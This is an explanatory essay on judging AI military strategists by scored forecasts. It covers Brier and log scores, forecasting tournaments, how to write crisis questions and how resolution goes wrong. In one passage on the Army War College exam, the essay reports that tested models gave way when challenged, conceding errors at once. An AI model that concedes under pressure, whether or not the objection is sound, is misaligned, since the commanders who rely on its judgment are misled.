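# Judging AI military strategists by their scored forecasts

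## Why forecasts are proposed as a record for AI strategists

An AI strategist is an AI system that proposes or chooses military plans at the level of campaigns or crises: where to attack, what to defend, when to escalate and when to stop. Defense analysts have begun to discuss such systems. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, set out four hypotheses about the nature of strategy made by AI agents. Leaders in the US Department of War are already adopting commercial AI tools, gradually, for simulated planning, analysis and decision support, according to Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*

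A commander who receives a plan from an AI strategist has to decide how far to trust it. The commander wants to know about the strategist's planning skill, the ability to find and choose actions that lead to good outcomes against an opponent who responds. For a human general, the obvious evidence is a campaign record, meaning results in real campaigns. But even human generals have few results to judge, because most states go years or decades between campaigns. Each result is also weak evidence of planning skill, since a poor plan can succeed because the attacker had three times the artillery, and a sound plan can fail because an ally pulled out. Nobody can run the campaign again with a different plan to see how much the plan mattered.

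The proposal is to ask the strategist for many probability forecasts instead. During one crisis, it might estimate the probability that the adversary will call up reservists by Friday, that a certain port will still be open at the end of the month, and that a neighboring country will close its airspace. An evaluator scores each forecast once the outcome is known. The dated forecasts, their outcomes and their scores make up a forecast record.

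This proposal rests on two claims. The first is that a forecast record grows faster than a campaign record, so an evaluator can tell good strategists from bad ones sooner. The second is that accurate forecasting goes along with planning skill, so the record is evidence of the skill the commander cares about. Each claim could be true without the other, so each needs its own test. For example, a record of daily rainfall forecasts would grow very quickly but would be almost no guide to generalship. The first claim fails if a hundred forecasts about one war all depend on the same few events, because they then provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent forecasts. The second could fail because a system might correctly predict that every proposed plan will fail and still be unable to devise one that works.

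### What a scored forecast is

A forecast needs a resolvable question, which means that a named source will answer it on a named date under rules fixed in advance. *Foresight in Decision Making* (Enderlein, 2018) gives the example, from an earlier forecasting project, of whether North Korea would attempt to launch a multistage rocket between 7 January and 1 September 2013. Without the end date, a forecaster who predicted a launch could keep saying it was still coming.

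Forecasts are given as numbers because words such as "likely" leave too much room for interpretation. In 1961, US military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion "a fair chance" of success. General David Gray said afterward that they had expected people to understand this as "not too good," but President Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall Brier score is the mean over all its questions. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief.

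A single score is weak evidence of skill, since good forecasters who say 80% should be wrong one time in five. Over many forecasts, an evaluator can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a strategist gives 80% to each of ten events. If eight happen, the strategist is well calibrated on those questions and its mean score is 0.16. If only five happen, it was overconfident, and its mean score of 0.34 is worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 50% every time.

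Useful forecasts need discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. If border clashes occur in one week out of ten, a strategist who says 10% every week is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning of which weeks will have clashes.

Forecast scores measure how well a strategist predicts outcomes, but its job is to cause them. Suppose it gives a besieged city a 90% chance of falling within a month, and the city falls. The forecast scores 0.01 whether the strategist's plan took the city or the garrison was about to run out of food anyway and the plan only added casualties. To choose a plan, the commander needs to know how likely the city is to fall if the army assaults it, and how likely if the army waits. An estimate of how likely an outcome is if someone takes a particular action is called a conditional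 forecast.

Government decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The essay *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* similarly criticizes the format of ordinary forecasting as passive, whereas strategy is about what one should do.

### Where the method comes from

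Scored forecasting of world politics began with a study of experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 subject-matter experts, on matters ranging from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the risk of war between countries, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts were overconfident and struggled to outperform even simple statistical models. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) later pointed out that wary professionals had agreed to take part only on a promise of anonymity, that there were no public winners or losers, and that nothing in the study's design pushed participants to do their best.

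In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, opened a forecasting tournament. Five university-based groups competed and were free to choose how to recruit forecasters and combine their answers. The intelligence community chose the questions, more than 200 in the first two years, on subjects such as oil prices, leadership turnover in Zimbabwe and clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. The official measure was the Brier score.

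The winner was the Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock, Mellers and their colleagues. They credited their results partly to better statistics and partly to what *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* calls training, teaming and tracking. Tracking meant grouping the most accurate 2% of forecasters each year to work together. These were the first superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. Their advantage lasted into the following year, which is a minimum requirement for a useful track record. Governments have since made forecasting of this kind routine. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) mentions the United Kingdom's Cosmic Bazaar and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which advises the US government.

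The tournaments showed that it is possible to write hundreds of resolvable questions about international affairs and to tell forecasters apart by their scores. They did not test planning. The volunteers who estimated the chance of a clash in the East China Sea, for example, were not commanding ships there or defending a plan of their own.

### Who has proposed judging strategists this way

No one appears to have published the full proposal that an AI military strategist, having fought no campaigns, be judged by its forecasts instead, though several works come close.

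The closest proposal for human strategists comes from the literature on forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and colleagues wanted to score the advocates of rival policies. They observed that people whose predictions fail tend to say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Defeated generals can make the same excuses. If both camps had put probabilities on resolvable questions beforehand, and one camp's were clearly closer to what happened, the other would be under pressure to admit a mistake, and the pressure would grow with each round it lost. This is a good reason to distrust a camp that keeps losing, but a weaker reason to adopt the winners' policy, because people can understand a situation well and still recommend the wrong response.

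Enderlein, a US Army infantry captain, proposed adding forecasting teams to military staffs for commanders at battalion level and above. Planning staffs would turn a commander's intelligence requirements into questions with two or three possible answers and an expiration date, and the teams would update their probabilities daily. He also wanted to make forecasting questions out of measures of effectiveness, the indicators a staff uses to judge whether an operation is achieving its aim. This would tie the forecasts to the plan, because the teams would be predicting whether the operation would do what its planners intended. But his scheme scores only the intelligence analysts, not the planners whose choices the forecasts are supposed to improve. He also noted that earlier research had dealt with geopolitical events, so the tactical version was untested.

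CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, recommended that government give "predictive mandates" to the small strategy cells inside its offices, which would bring forecasting a little closer to the planners. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* gives the reasoning behind such proposals, which is that every policy and every strategy is a claim about how the future will go. That is true, but a strategy claims that a certain action will lead to a certain result. The forecasts that would test it are therefore conditional, and they can be checked only for the action that was chosen.

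Among writing on AI, Ozzie Gooen's *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* probably comes closest to this proposal. Gooen answers the objection that AI will stay weak at strategic thinking because nobody can check the results. He lists several "strong verification methods", including forecasting ability, performance in strategy-heavy games such as Civilization 5, and success at predicting how particular experts would answer a strategic question after deliberation. He discusses strategic analysis in general, with examples mostly from business and public policy. He offers the list as a suggestion and gives no data on whether the three methods would rank AI systems in the same order.

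*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, groups forecasting and geopolitical strategy together as kinds of understanding, and recommends that AI systems start building a track record early so that people can better judge their trustworthiness later. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes an automated scenario planner that would compare the consequences of different actions. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, so *Design sketches* suggests using the parts of past scenarios that have resolved to help judge how much to trust the rest.

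That last suggestion is a general version of the claim about relevance, and it depends on how alike the two parts are. In a war plan, the steps that resolve early tend to be the easy ones to predict, such as whether a convoy arrives or whether parliament approves the money. Predicting how the enemy will respond to a move nobody has tried before is a different sort of problem, and a good score on convoys may not carry over to it. Forethought also expects progress to be harder to secure in scenario planning than in forecasting, because the feedback is slower and noisier.

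Some researchers assume that forecasting ability is connected to strategic ability. Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, defines strategic foresight as the capacity to judge uncertain, high-stakes outcomes accurately before they unfold, and tests large language models by having them rank 30 live Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. Under that definition, an accurate forecaster has strategic foresight. But the models ranked ventures that other people were running, and the test did not show whether the models could have run one better. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, also study strategic reasoning through forecasts, using 1,417 questions about events that had already happened.

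One objection to the whole approach is that past average performance means little to someone making a single, high-stakes decision. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* lists this among the usual explanations for why institutions have been slow to take up forecasting. As stated, the objection is too broad, since it would count equally against a general's past victories. It does have force when the record consists of routine questions and the decision is unusual, as decisions about war often are.

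### The alternative of a strategy exam

The US Army War College has tried a much quicker test. Its students, who are senior officers, take an oral comprehensive exam after their core courses. In February and March 2026, three faculty panels gave the same exam by voice to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude 4.6 and Grok 4.2, in a pilot that Boyce and colleagues call MilBench. (*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes an unrelated Army tool with the same name, which measures knowledge of Army subjects.) The panels asked two or three questions from that year's list of twelve, added impromptu follow-ups, and graded each model on integrating course concepts, strategic thinking and communication.

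All four models passed, with combined grades from B to A. Claude averaged 3.98 out of 4.333, and the others averaged between 3.28 and 3.38. Boyce and colleagues report that Claude's lead was statistically significant, but their analysis treated every category grade as a separate observation, even though a few examiners each gave several grades in the same sessions. The evidence is therefore weaker than 13 to 16 independent grades per model would be. All eight examiners knew they were questioning an AI system, and they disagreed widely about how well it did. One comment compared the performance to that of the top students of the past five years, while another called it "barely passing." One examiner gave grades that averaged in the A range but, in a survey afterward, predicted grades from below average to failing.

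A MilBench grade is not a record of a model's forecasts or campaigns. A model can earn an A for a well-organized answer on deterring China, and that grade doesn't depend on what China does next. Boyce and colleagues say the exam assesses whether someone has an adequate grasp of strategic frameworks, but not how they make independent decisions when the stakes are high. Other benchmarks test decisions more directly. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *WARBENCH* to include the legal constraints of international humanitarian law and the fog of war, which they say existing tests typically neglect.

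The examiners also found that the models gave way when challenged. When told of a planning error, Claude immediately replied, "Of course. You're right." Conceding is right only if the objection is good, so such a reply is hard to judge in an oral exam. Forecasts would make this easier, because an evaluator could compare the strategist's dated original probability and its revised one with the outcome to see which was closer. Over many revisions, the evaluator could learn whether the strategist changes its mind for good reasons.

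A forecasting test could easily have missed a failure that occurred in one of the War College's war-gaming exercises. A generative AI system failed to point planners toward Taiwan, a critical variable, because the topic was missing from the data it had for the scenario. Anyone writing a forecasting question about Taiwan would already have identified the topic, and the system could have scored well just by giving a sensible estimate.

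## Writing questions about battles, crises and adversary moves

A commander's worries rarely come in the form of resolvable questions. For example, "Will the adversary blockade the island this year?" has an end date and a yes-or-no answer, but it doesn't define what counts as a blockade, and a navy can cut off shipping without announcing one. If the adversary closes part of the sea for a ten-day exercise and its coast guard inspects some of the freighters that sail anyway, two honest evaluators could disagree on the answer.

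Question writers can catch vague wording by imagining a clairvoyant who can see everything that will happen but cannot ask what the question means. If the clairvoyant could not answer, the question is too vague. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, expects rigorous tournament questions to pass this "clairvoyance test."

### Turning one concern into seven questions

An evaluator can make the blockade question more precise by listing the acts that would make up a blockade, lead to it or follow from it. Records of past crises help in making that list. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2022) describes how coders went sentence by sentence through narratives of 471 international crises and classified what each side did, using 117 types of behavior, including ultimatums, mobilizations, exercises, deployments, blockades, bombardments and retreats.

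With such a list at hand, an evaluator writing on 1 January might ask the following questions about an imaginary island.

| Question | Source | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 March, will the island's defense ministry report 40 or more adversary warships nearby on a single day? | The ministry's daily count | Use the first figure published. Coast guard ships do not count. |
| By 30 June, will the adversary's government order foreign merchant ships to get its permission before entering the island's ports? | The government's website | The order counts even if it avoids the word "blockade." A closure of under 72 hours for an exercise does not. |
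| By 30 June, will the adversary's forces board a merchant ship bound for the island? | Two of three named news agencies | Fishing boats do not count. |
| By 30 September, will an adversary missile, drone or shell hit the island? | Two of three named news agencies | Debris from an intercepted missile does not count. |
| By 30 September, will either side lose a warship to an attack? | The ship's own government, or satellite images from a named company | A damaged ship that stays afloat does not count. |
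| By 31 December, will an allied navy escort a merchant ship into one of the island's ports? | The ally's defense ministry | Warships that are merely in the area do not count. |
| In any month this year, will cargo arrivals at the main port fall below half of the same month last year? | The port authority's monthly figures | If the authority stops publishing, use a named ship-tracking company. |

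Together, the answers would distinguish a show of force from an attempt to cut the island off. Many warships and no boardings would suggest a show of force, while an order to merchant ships followed by a collapse in cargo would effectively be a blockade. The escort question should be handled separately if the strategist is advising the ally, because the strategist's own plan could then change the answer.

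The rules are detailed because people disagree about military events even when they have a finished account in front of them. Agreement among the expert coders in the crisis study was 65%, ranging from 75–80% for the broadest categories to 50–60% for the finest. Coders could also record the same statement as a threat to do something or as a promise not to do it. This is why the question about merchant ships concerns a published order rather than whether the adversary "threatened" the island.

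### Choosing what kind of question to ask

Battles seem ideal for scoring because they usually have a winner. The *Interstate War Battle dataset (1823–2003)* (Min, 2021) lists the dates and outcomes of 1,708 battles, of which only 74 were inconclusive. Min's later book, *Words of War*, defines a battle as a clash between state forces, at a specific time and place, over a contested strategic objective such as a fort or a city. The attacker wins by taking the objective and the defender by keeping it.

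The winner of a battle may end up worse off in the war. In 1941, German troops captured Kiev and claimed over 600,000 Soviet casualties, so Min's data count the battle as a German victory. But the battle delayed the German advance on Moscow, which gave Stalin time to build new defenses around the capital. A strategist that had forecast the fall of Kiev would have scored well, even if it had also advised the Germans to attack the city.

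Crisis questions, such as whether a standoff will end in war, are closer to what a commander wants to know, but crises are rare and can take months to end. Questions about adversary moves come up more often and resolve sooner. They also cover the opponent's choices, which a planner has to anticipate. They are probably the best of these options for judging a strategist, with some battle and crisis questions added to check that it also understands what the moves will lead to.

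The evaluator must also choose between yes-or-no questions and quantities. Yes-or-no questions are simple to score but lose information. A strategist that expects 45 warships and one that expects 200 would both answer yes to the question about 40. Asking about several thresholds, such as 40, 80 and 160, recovers much of the difference. Quantities work well for things that someone counts routinely, such as cargo arrivals, but badly for casualties. *Words of War* reports casualty estimates from 100,000 to 500,000 for the battle of Manila in the Second World War, so nobody could settle a question about whether casualties there exceeded 200,000.

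Short horizons produce scores sooner, but many strategic decisions depend on what will happen years later. In Tetlock's experience, superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead, but hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance at five years, so there is a limit to how far ahead it is worth asking. Evaluators can ask the same question at several horizons. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, does this with questions built from data series. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used a sample of 200 such questions, which produced 591 outcomes to score, though three outcomes for one question are less informative than outcomes for three unrelated questions.

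At any horizon, the answer to a question can depend on its exact closing date. In 1897 the Greeks held the town of Velestino against a Turkish attack on 30 April and lost it on 6 May. A forecaster who gave Greece a 90% chance of holding the town would have scored 0.01 if the question closed at the end of April and 0.81 if it closed a week later.

### The trade-off between precision and relevance

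Every question in the table is narrower than the commander's original question. Someone who believes that the adversary would never risk a blockade could dismiss any one of the answers, for example by explaining forty warships as posturing or a boarding as one captain's decision.

Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers care about things like Vladimir Putin's geopolitical intentions or the robustness of the Chinese political system, which no source will settle on a named date. The questions a source can settle tend to be small. A clash between the Chinese and Philippine navies, for example, reveals little about what China wants. Tetlock acknowledges the criticism that tournaments resemble the drunkard who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He says researchers know a good deal about measuring accuracy but much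 less about measuring the quality of questions.

His reply is to ask clusters of small questions that each bear on the large one. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, he would ask about attempts to interdict US naval forces, clashes with Japan over contested islands, fishing rights, moves against the Philippines at Second Thomas Shoal, drone sales and defense spending. Several answers pointing the same way should shift the argument, though no single one would settle it.

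How far an answer should shift belief between two views depends on how much more likely that answer is under one view than under the other. Suppose a military staff thinks there is a 10% chance that the adversary has decided on a blockade, which is odds of 1 to 9. The staff puts the chance of seeing 40 warships by March at 60% if the adversary has decided and 10% if it has not. The likelihood ratio is 60% to 10%, or 6. If the warships appear, the odds become 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of a blockade decision. If they do not, the ratio is 40% to 90%, and the chance falls to about 5%.

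Now suppose the staff thinks a boarding is twice as likely if the adversary has decided on a blockade. Seeing one as well would raise the chance of a blockade decision from 40% to 57%, provided the boarding is new evidence. If a fleet that size would board ships whatever the government had decided, the estimate stays at 40%. A question about whether the adversary's defense budget will rise doesn't help either if the budget would rise with or without a blockade decision.

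The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a country could do several of the aggressive things in a cluster, each for its own local reason, without being any readier for a major aggressive decision. Tetlock agreed that a cluster "doesn't necessarily mean anything of the sort" and defended it only as a way to tip a debate. The problem is harder for an evaluator, because the outcomes test the strategist's forecasts of the small events but not its judgment of what they mean. A strategist could correctly predict the warships and the boarding and still be wrong to conclude that a blockade is coming. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* recommends modeling the link between the events and the conclusion with Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one proposition depends on others. These networks make the assumptions behind that link easier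 to inspect but don't show that they are correct.

Tetlock discusses two ways to tie the small questions more closely to the large one. The first, which he credits to Drazen Prelec of MIT, is to have forecasters also predict what an expert panel will later conclude, for example about whether Russia has become more aggressive. The panel's verdict can stand in for an answer to the large question, although the forecasters are then partly predicting the experts' opinions. The second extends his idea of scoring rival policy camps. Each camp would write ten or twenty questions that it expects to answer better than its opponents, and to win it would have to do better on the opponents' questions too. An evaluator could do the same with two AI strategists that recommend different plans, by asking each to name the events that would show the other to be wrong.

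### How many questions there are to ask

The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025) lists 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, or about five a year. Asking forecasters directly whether a crisis will break out would be hard. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, identify a crisis by whether leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting. Outsiders may not learn what leaders perceived until much later, and an earlier version of the data included 109 cases in which only one side thought it was in a crisis. The list also appears years after the events. For a forecast due this year, an evaluator would have to ask about visible acts instead.

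Once a crisis has begun, there is much more to ask about. Douglass and colleagues recorded 18,783 events in their 471 crises, or about 40 per crisis. Five crises a year would therefore produce roughly 200 moves a year. They describe their data as a lower bound on how much happens. For example, they compiled a list of 51 events that several accounts mentioned from 2,020 documents about the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the narrative their coders worked from included only 17 of them. But a fast crisis may leave no time to write a question about a move before it happens.

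Min's 1,708 battles come from 97 wars between states. The two world wars account for about 47% of the battles, and the other 95 wars average between nine and ten each, so the overall average of about 18 per war is misleading. Coverage also varies. The data include only 50 battles for the whole Vietnam War and one for the two-month Saudi-Yemeni War of 1934. Outside the world wars, there are about five recorded battles a year across the 181 years of data.

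Evaluators could have foreseen only some of these battles. A third lasted a single day and three-quarters lasted less than two weeks. The battle of Jutland in 1916 began when a British fleet happened upon a German scouting squadron, so nobody could have written a question about it the week before. Sieges are better suited to forecasting. When Pakistani forces besieged Skardu for six months during the Kashmir War of 1947–49, an evaluator could have asked every week whether the city would fall.

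Databases of individual violent events are far larger. The *Conflict Index* from ACLED, an organization that tracks political violence worldwide, counts 204,605 events between 1 December 2024 and 28 November 2025, over 40% of them in Ukraine and Palestine. In Ukraine alone, ACLED recorded about 26,500 clashes in the first 11 months of 2025, or nearly 80 a day, according to The Kyiv Independent. Asking whether there will be a clash tomorrow would therefore be pointless. An evaluator can instead ask in advance about totals, such as whether clashes in one province will rise by a quarter next month.

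There are enough conflicts to supply many such questions. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, so one question per conflict per month would make 780 a year. Many would concern the same few wars, so forecasts on them would tend to be right or wrong together. Few would concern wars between states, which are closest to a campaign strategist's work, because Rustad counts only eight international conflicts in 2025, up from four the year before.

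### Who should write the questions

An evaluator who works with commanders can ask about what they need to know. Good Judgment, a company that sells the services of superforecasters, takes its topics from decision-makers for this reason. Its *Not So Fast* warns that forecasts otherwise risk becoming "a parlor game" and points out that one of ForecastBench's example questions was whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company has a commercial interest in how AI systems compare with superforecasters, but it is right that football questions reveal little about strategy. Custom questions take work to write, and they inherit the blind spots of whoever writes them.

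Prediction markets, where people bet on events, provide questions that already have settlement rules. They also provide a price, which is a useful comparison but easy to copy. Good Judgment cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. An evaluator who uses market questions should therefore hide the price from the strategist, or give credit only for improving on it.

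Conflict data let an evaluator produce questions from a template with almost no effort, but the answers to many of them may be nearly certain. Murphy's test included 40 ForecastBench questions based on ACLED data. Half were about whether some kind of violence would rise to more than ten times its recent average, and none of those 20 came true. Of the other 20, five did. A strategist with no information about any of the countries could assign 2% to every tenfold rise and 50% to everything else. It would score 0.0004 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, for an average of 0.125, which looks respectable. The easy questions also make differences in skill look smaller. If one strategist beats another by 0.04 on the harder half and they tie on the rest, its lead over the whole set is only 0.02.

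Questions about a tenfold rise in violence are worth asking because a commander would badly want warning of one. But if none of the questions in a set is followed by such a rise, the evaluator cannot tell which strategist would have predicted one. The evaluator could report these questions separately and keep collecting them until some of the events have happened.

Language models can now write more varied questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 starting texts, mostly news articles, and had them search the web and draft questions. Other agents rejected drafts that were ambiguous, trivial or hard to settle, leaving 1,499 of 14,073. The whole set took less than a week to generate, and about 350 questions concerned international security, Gaza war diplomacy or Iran's nuclear program.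 Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions were too flawed to settle or lacked the necessary data, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform with human-written questions.

About 29% of their questions resolved yes. Tetlock reports a similar split in the last year of his tournament, about 70 to 30 in favor of the status quo. A strategist could use this pattern to forecast 30% every time and score about 0.21 without any information about the events, which is better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

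### How settling a question goes wrong

An evaluator who scores forecasts during a war can easily treat an event that hasn't happened yet as one that won't happen. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked language models 42 questions about the Middle East war that began in February 2026. They counted an event as not occurring if it hadn't happened by the time they were writing, which was at least a week after each question's date. Their paper is dated 18 March, so an event asked about on 27 February had at most 19 days to happen, and one asked about on 6 March had at most 12. One question was whether Iran was likely to withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which a government could easily take months to do. If a model gave that a 70% chance with the whole year in mind, its Brier score would be 0.49 if the question was scored after two weeks without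 a withdrawal, and 0.09 if it was scored after Iran withdrew in November.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat their scores as secondary to the models' reasoning. But the wording of their questions would cause trouble in a forecast record. Several questions begin with "could," and it may be true that Iran *could* disrupt shipping whether or not it ever does. Putting an end date in each question and replacing "could" with "will" would fix both faults.

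Control of a town is often still disputed after a question's deadline. In November 2025, Russia's chief of the general staff claimed the full capture of the Ukrainian town of Kupiansk. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Nov. 17-24, 2025* (2025) found that the Russian ministry's video evidence came mainly from districts that Russia had long held, and that an independent map showed little change in the front line. An evaluator who relied on Russian official statements would have recorded the town as captured.

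Relying on a single map has its own risks. Bettors on the site Polymarket had put $1.3 million on whether Russia would take Myrnohrad, another Ukrainian town, by 15 November. Under Polymarket's rules, the town would count as taken if any part of one intersection appeared in red on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. Shortly before the market settled, someone at ISW edited the map to show a Russian advance for which there was little evidence, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Polymarket paid the winners, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map. ISW (2025) confirmed that the edit was "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologized. Its statement did not mention betting, and the editor's motive remains unproven.

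Polymarket later asked whether Russia would take all of Myrnohrad by 31 December. It required the whole municipality to be red on ISW's map and named a second map to use if ISW's was unavailable. These rules would not have solved the November problem, because ISW's map was available but wrong. A better rule would require two maps to agree and allow a few days for corrections. ISW has since added a notice showing when each day's changes are final, so a question can also specify the final version.

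People may also pressure a source to change its report. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of the *Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside a Jerusalem suburb. Bettors with money on whether Iran would strike Israel that day sent him death threats to make him change the story, as he describes in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *Washington Post* report on the messages. Private questions about an AI strategist would not attract gamblers, but an evaluator who copies a public market's settlement also copies any error that such pressure causes.

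Other errors come from the evaluator's bookkeeping. World Monitor, a website that publishes AI forecasts about geopolitics and economics, also publishes a scorecard of their results. In October 2026 an audit found that it had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored others on a later probability than the one first published. Habib (2026), in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, now warns readers that the figures he gave in July are unreliable. Of the 124 resolved entries in those figures, 92 were forecasts that World Monitor had thrown out because their criteria were too vague. An evaluator can prevent most of these errors by locking the original probability, giving each question a single entry and saving a copy of the evidence that settled it.

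AI agents can take over much of the settling, but they make mistakes. Bosse and colleagues had a human expert check 100 of their automated settlements. Two had the wrong answer, and two more should have been thrown out. One of the models they used tended to accept search-result snippets without checking whether the question allowed the source. Such errors distort scores most for a strategist that is confident and right. If it gives 95% to events that all happen, its Brier score should be 0.0025, but two wrong settlements in a hundred raise that to about 0.02. Careful checking took the expert 13 minutes per question, and at that rate all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. It would be faster to check a random sample, along with every question on which a confident strategist appears to have been badly wrong.

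## Scoring the forecasts and choosing a comparison

Suppose a strategist believes there is a 30% chance that the adversary will close a strait this month. The commander needs to hear 30%, and under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, reporting 30% also gives the strategist the best expected score.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Call the probability the strategist believes q and the probability it states p. Its Brier score will be (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so its expected score is

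q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The strategist cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so its expected score is lowest when it reports the probability it believes. If it believes the probability is 30%, its expected score is 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.25 for reporting either 10% or 50%.

Some reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the evaluator used the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap, a strategist that believed the risk was 30% and reported p would have an expected score of 0.3 + 0.4p. It would do best by reporting 0%, which would leave the commander unaware of the risk to the strait.

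Published Brier scores use more than one scale. Early tournament papers added the squared errors for "yes" and "no," which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. Their scale runs from 0 to 2, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) still uses this scale. Halving these scores makes them comparable with the ones here.

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has instead published a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always saying 50% scores 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds wrote in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index is proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader questioned this, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, conceded the error. On a single question, the index depends only on the plain gap between forecast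 and outcome, so it has the fault described above.

### The log score and rare catastrophes

If one strategist puts the chance of a war at 0.1%, another puts it at 2%, and the war breaks out, their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.960. These scores are almost equally bad, although the second strategist thought the war 20 times as likely.

The log score, which is also proper, separates them more clearly. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better.

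| | Says 0.1% | Says 2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score if war breaks out | 0.998 | 0.960 | 0.038 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.000001 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Log score if war breaks out | 6.91 | 3.91 | 3.00 |
| Log score if it does not | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains that an error of a given size adds the same expected penalty under the Brier score at any probability, while the log score penalizes errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. For example, forecasting a 0.1% chance of war when the true chance is 2% adds the same expected Brier penalty as forecasting 48.1% when the true chance is 50%. Under the log score, the first error adds about 57 times as large a penalty as the second.

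The log score therefore suits war-or-no-war questions better, because the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in fifty could determine whether a commander disperses aircraft or keeps reserves ready. But a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so the evaluator should set a floor on forecasts, such as 0.1%. Even with that floor, one wrongly settled question could add a penalty of 6.91 to a confident strategist's score, about as much as ten forecasts of 50% would add. The Brier score is safer for routine questions, which an evaluator may not have time to check by hand.

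MacKay also describes a proper score for exceptional events such as earthquakes. It behaves much like the log score at low probabilities but penalizes false alarms less. A forecaster who gives a 99.9% chance to an event that doesn't happen loses about 1 point instead of 6.9.

### What a Brier score is made of

Suppose a strategist forecasts, for each of 20 crises, whether troops will exchange fire within a month. It can earn a mediocre Brier score by misjudging which crises are dangerous, or by judging that well but stating the wrong probabilities. An evaluator can tell these two errors apart by splitting the score into parts.

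| Stated probability | Crises | Exchanges of fire | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 1 × 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90 |
| 40% | 5 | 1 | 1 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.00 |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |

The errors add up to 2.75, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.1375.

Part of that score, called the uncertainty, comes from the crises. Troops exchanged fire in six of the 20, or 30%, so the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored the same 0.21.

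Calibration error raises the score. For each group of forecasts, the evaluator squares the gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened, then averages over all the forecasts. Events in the 10% group happened 10% of the time, those in the 40% group 20% of the time, and those in the 90% group 80% of the time. The calibration error is therefore (10 × 0² + 5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.1²) / 20 = 0.0125.

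Discrimination, which lowers the score, measures how far each group's frequency was from the overall 30%. Here it is (10 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.5²) / 20 = 0.085. The score is then 0.21 + 0.0125 − 0.085 = 0.1375, as before. This breakdown is exact when all the forecasts in a group are the same.

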